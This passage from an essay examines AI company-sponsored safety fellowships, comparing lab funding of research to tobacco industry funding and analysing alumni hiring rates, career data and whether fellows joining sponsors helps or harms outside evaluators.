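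In Abdalla and Abdalla's data, the rate is the same, 58%, for everyone in these departments who worked on AI, so companies seem to have been funding AI research in general rather than targeting their critics. The rates depend on what professors chose to list on their websites. None of the figures show that anyone changed a finding, and the researchers say they can't prove that the companies meant to influence academics. They argue that money can influence academics even without that intent, as people grow used to the funder's view of a problem.

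Their main comparison is with tobacco. Cigarette companies set up what became the Council for Tobacco Research, which by 1986 claimed to have given over $130 million to independent research and produced nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the science was good, but most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking. The lawyers who often made the funding decisions rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They preferred research on the basic science of cancer, or on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds. The public learned the reasons for these choices only when lawsuits forced the companies to release their documents.

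AI companies are doing almost the opposite of what tobacco companies did, since their fellowships pay people to look for dangers in AI. The two cases would be more alike if a lab were funding research on distant dangers to draw attention away from present ones. The gaps that Strauss and colleagues found are equally consistent with that motive and with a sincere belief that the distant dangers are worse. Nobody has produced a document showing that a lab uses its fellowship as a distraction.

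Abdalla and Abdalla also acknowledge that tobacco is an imperfect comparison, partly because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. They point out that critical research on an AI system often requires the company's permission, so researchers may have to accept a conflict of interest to do the work at all. The same difficulty applies to fellows. Abdalla and Abdalla would prefer to keep researchers and companies financially apart, and to have laws force the companies to open their systems to outsiders. Without such laws, a rule against company money would not give fellows the access they need to examine the systems they criticize.

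### The hope of a job

Anthropic has hired more than a third of its past fellows, so many fellows can realistically hope for a job there. That hope gives them a reason to avoid work that might annoy the company, even if nobody there would object to it. The pressure is stronger because the mentor who supervises a fellow's project is also likely to have a say in whether the fellow is hired.

The hope of a job could encourage fellows to criticize a company's models but discourage them from criticizing its management. Safety teams want people who can find flaws, so a fellow who found a bad one in Claude might well improve their chances of being hired. A paper arguing that Anthropic should have delayed a release wouldn't demonstrate the skills that most research teams look for, and might embarrass the fellow's mentor.

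Fellows at independent programs may want the same jobs as fellows at company programs. A MATS fellow with an Anthropic mentor has nearly as much reason to please that mentor as one of Anthropic's own fellows does. The MATS fellow can rely on a separate research manager and doesn't get a stipend from the company, but will probably want a reference from the mentor.

This kind of influence is the hardest to study from outside because there is no record when a fellow quietly drops an idea. An anonymous survey could ask fellows whether they had avoided a topic or softened a conclusion because of a possible employer. It would also need to cover independent programs, because if fellows there gave the same answers, the cause would be the job market in a small field rather than company sponsorship.

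### Where alumni go

*Where do AI safety fellows go* is the largest public count of AI safety fellows' careers. It covers 647 LinkedIn profiles of people who had attended nine fellowships. Of these, 218 came from MATS, 118 from GovAI, and the rest from ERA, Pivotal, Talos Network, Apart Labs, PIBBSS, the Tarbell journalism program and IAPS.

About 80% were working in AI safety, most of them at nonprofits. The compiler produced both results quickly, using AI tools and personal judgment about what counted as safety work, and calls them "directional". The data on people who moved between fellowships are more reliable, because collecting them mainly involved reading profiles. Overall, 11% went on to another fellowship, with rates of 20% at ERA and 7% at MATS.

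The dataset includes only people who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, who the compiler estimates make up a third to half of all alumni. If it covers half, the true share working in AI safety could be anywhere from 40% to 90%, depending on what the other alumni do. The dataset's figure of 80% is probably too high, because people who have left the field have less reason to mention the fellowship. But a reader suggested that some senior people remove it from their profiles to avoid unwanted messages, which would bias the figure downward.

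The other gap in the dataset matters more here. None of the nine programs is run by a lab, so the data can't provide a sponsor hiring rate or show whether company fellows have different careers. Most alumni of these independent programs who stayed in the field seem to work at nonprofits, while over 35% of Anthropic's past fellows joined Anthropic. The sponsor probably accounts for much of that difference, but people who want to work at Anthropic are also more likely to apply to its program.

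The compiler estimates that around 30 alumni, or 4.5%, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. If that is roughly right, few fellows from independent programs end up making AI more capable. The estimate excludes alumni on the labs' safety teams, so it doesn't measure how many work at the labs in total.

### Should safety researchers join the sponsor?

Supporters of company hiring argue that it puts safety researchers alongside the people building AI systems, gives them access to training data, unreleased models and records of real use, and lets them fix problems before a product reaches the public. Critics reply that every researcher who joins a lab is one fewer for the evaluators, governments and universities that ought to check the labs' work.

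The case for joining depends on whether researchers inside a company can change what it does. Sometimes they can, as with the fellow's defense against jailbreaks, which an outsider would have found much harder to get Anthropic to use. But that was a technical improvement the company wanted. OpenAI's Superalignment team had two prominent leaders and still lasted only ten months.

Employees also have less freedom to speak. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that relying on a company's money limits an organization's criticism, while relying on the company for access limits what it can test. A fellow who takes a job at the sponsor gets far better access but becomes much more dependent on its money. In November 2026, an item in the *Archive* (2026) of 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, complained of "dubious firings, and fresh clauses gagging staff" at AI companies. 80,000 Hours still presented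 pressuring these companies as a job that people can do from inside or outside.

The case for joining also assumes that the company wouldn't otherwise have hired someone just as good. If Anthropic would have filled the same safety job with an equally careful person, the fellow makes little difference to its models. A fellowship can add more by helping a company find people it would have overlooked, such as physicists with no background in AI. It can also lead the company to create a safety job it wouldn't otherwise have, but only its managers could know whether that happens.

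Whether company fellowships draw researchers away from other institutions depends on what the fellows would have done instead. A government institute loses a researcher when someone turns it down to join Anthropic, but not when that person would otherwise have stayed at an ordinary software company. Anthropic recruits people from outside the field, which suggests that many of its fellows would have stayed in jobs like that, but it hasn't published what they planned to do before they applied.

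The effect on other organizations also depends on how easily they can replace the people they lose. Fellowships turn away most applicants, so there is no general shortage of people who want to do this research. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* argues that almost all entry programs are aimed at researchers, although research is not the most neglected career in the field. If so, governments and nonprofits may have the most trouble filling jobs in policy, management or communication, and a company that hires another researcher isn't taking the person they need most.

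Founders are much harder to replace. According to MATS, its alumni co-founded Apollo Research, which OpenAI has since brought in to assess its models. If Apollo's founders had gone from MATS to safety jobs at OpenAI, there might have been one fewer organization able to do that. Most fellows will never start an evaluator, but a high sponsor hiring rate could do harm if sponsors hire even a few who otherwise would.

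A job at a lab isn't always permanent. Strauss and colleagues observe that academics constantly move into company labs and back. An evaluator or government can learn things from a former employee that it couldn't learn any other way. This benefit depends on employees leaving, which high pay and company shares discourage, and on contracts that let them use what they learned.

A program can also send fellows to other organizations while the sponsor hires some itself. The table shows how this might work for 100 fellows. The hiring rate is close to a real figure, but the other numbers are invented.

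| | Hopeful case | Worrying case |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows the sponsor hires | 35 | 35 |
| Of those, fellows who would otherwise have joined an outside safety organization | 10 | 25 |
| Other fellows who join an outside safety organization only because of the program | 20 | 10 |
| Net change for outside organizations | +10 | −15 |

The sponsor hiring rate is the same in both cases, so it can't settle the argument by itself.

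A fair test would follow two groups for several years: fellows, and applicants who narrowly missed a place. If the rejected applicants joined evaluators, governments and universities more often than the fellows did, the program would be drawing people away from those organizations. If they mostly returned to ordinary software jobs, the program would be bringing new people into the field. The companies could start with the applications they already have, and an independent researcher could do the analysis without publishing names.
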